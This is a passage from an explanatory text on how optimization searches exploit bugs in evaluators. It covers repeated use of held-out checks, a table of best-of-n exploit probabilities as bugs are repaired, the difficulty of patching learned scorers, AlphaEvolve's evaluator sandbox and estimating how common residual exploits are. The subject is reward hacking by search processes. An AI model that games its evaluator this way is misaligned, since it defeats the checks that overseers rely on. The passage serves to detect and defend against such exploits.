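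Even an outside check gives less protection the more often it is used. When a winner fails, designers naturally change something, run the search again and test the new winner. If every winner is an exploit and the check misses 1% of them at random, the chance that at least one passes is about 10% after ten attempts and 50% after 69. The risk is far lower than with a check that the search uses thousands of times, but designers should count how often they have used the check and keep some tests in reserve.

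### Repairing one fault after another

When a check exposes an exploit, engineers usually repair the evaluator and run the search again, which may then return the next-best exploit. Suppose an evaluator has ten bugs, each of which affects one candidate in a million and makes it outscore every unaffected candidate. The table gives the chance that best-of-n returns an exploit.

| Bugs repaired | n = 10,000 | n = 10 million |
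|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | practically 100% |
| 5 | 4.9% | practically 100% |
| 9 | 1.0% | 99.995% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

Each repair lowers the risk a little in the smaller search, but in the larger one the first nine seem to make no difference. The evaluator is fixed only after the tenth, so an engineer who stopped after five might wrongly conclude that it was beyond repair.

The same table contains the best argument for patching. While any bug remains, nearly every run of the larger search returns an exploit that reveals one, so about ten runs are enough to find them all. A strong search is therefore a good way to test the evaluator, as long as somebody inspects its results before using them.

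This works if the faults are few and each repair removes one without adding another. Two repairs were enough for Sims's simulator, but Punch's carbon model does not meet these conditions. Learned scores seem even harder to repair, as Nguyen and colleagues found when they retrained their digit classifier. A neural network can be wrong about any of an enormous number of inputs, while a simulator has a limited amount of code to check for bugs.

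Bäuerle and colleagues report that experts inside Google DeepMind spent many months discovering which constraints and scores led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The interface they built lets users test the initial program and the evaluator in a sandbox, which catches common mistakes before a long run.

An engineer who has repaired every known bug can run another search to estimate how common the remaining exploits are. If she draws ten million random candidates from the base distribution, inspects the top-ranked ones and finds no exploit, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10 million candidates from that distribution are exploits able to outrank honest ones. She only has to inspect the top candidates because the ranking puts such exploits first. The estimate does not apply to an evolution strategy, which soon moves to candidates that the base distribution would almost never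 produce.
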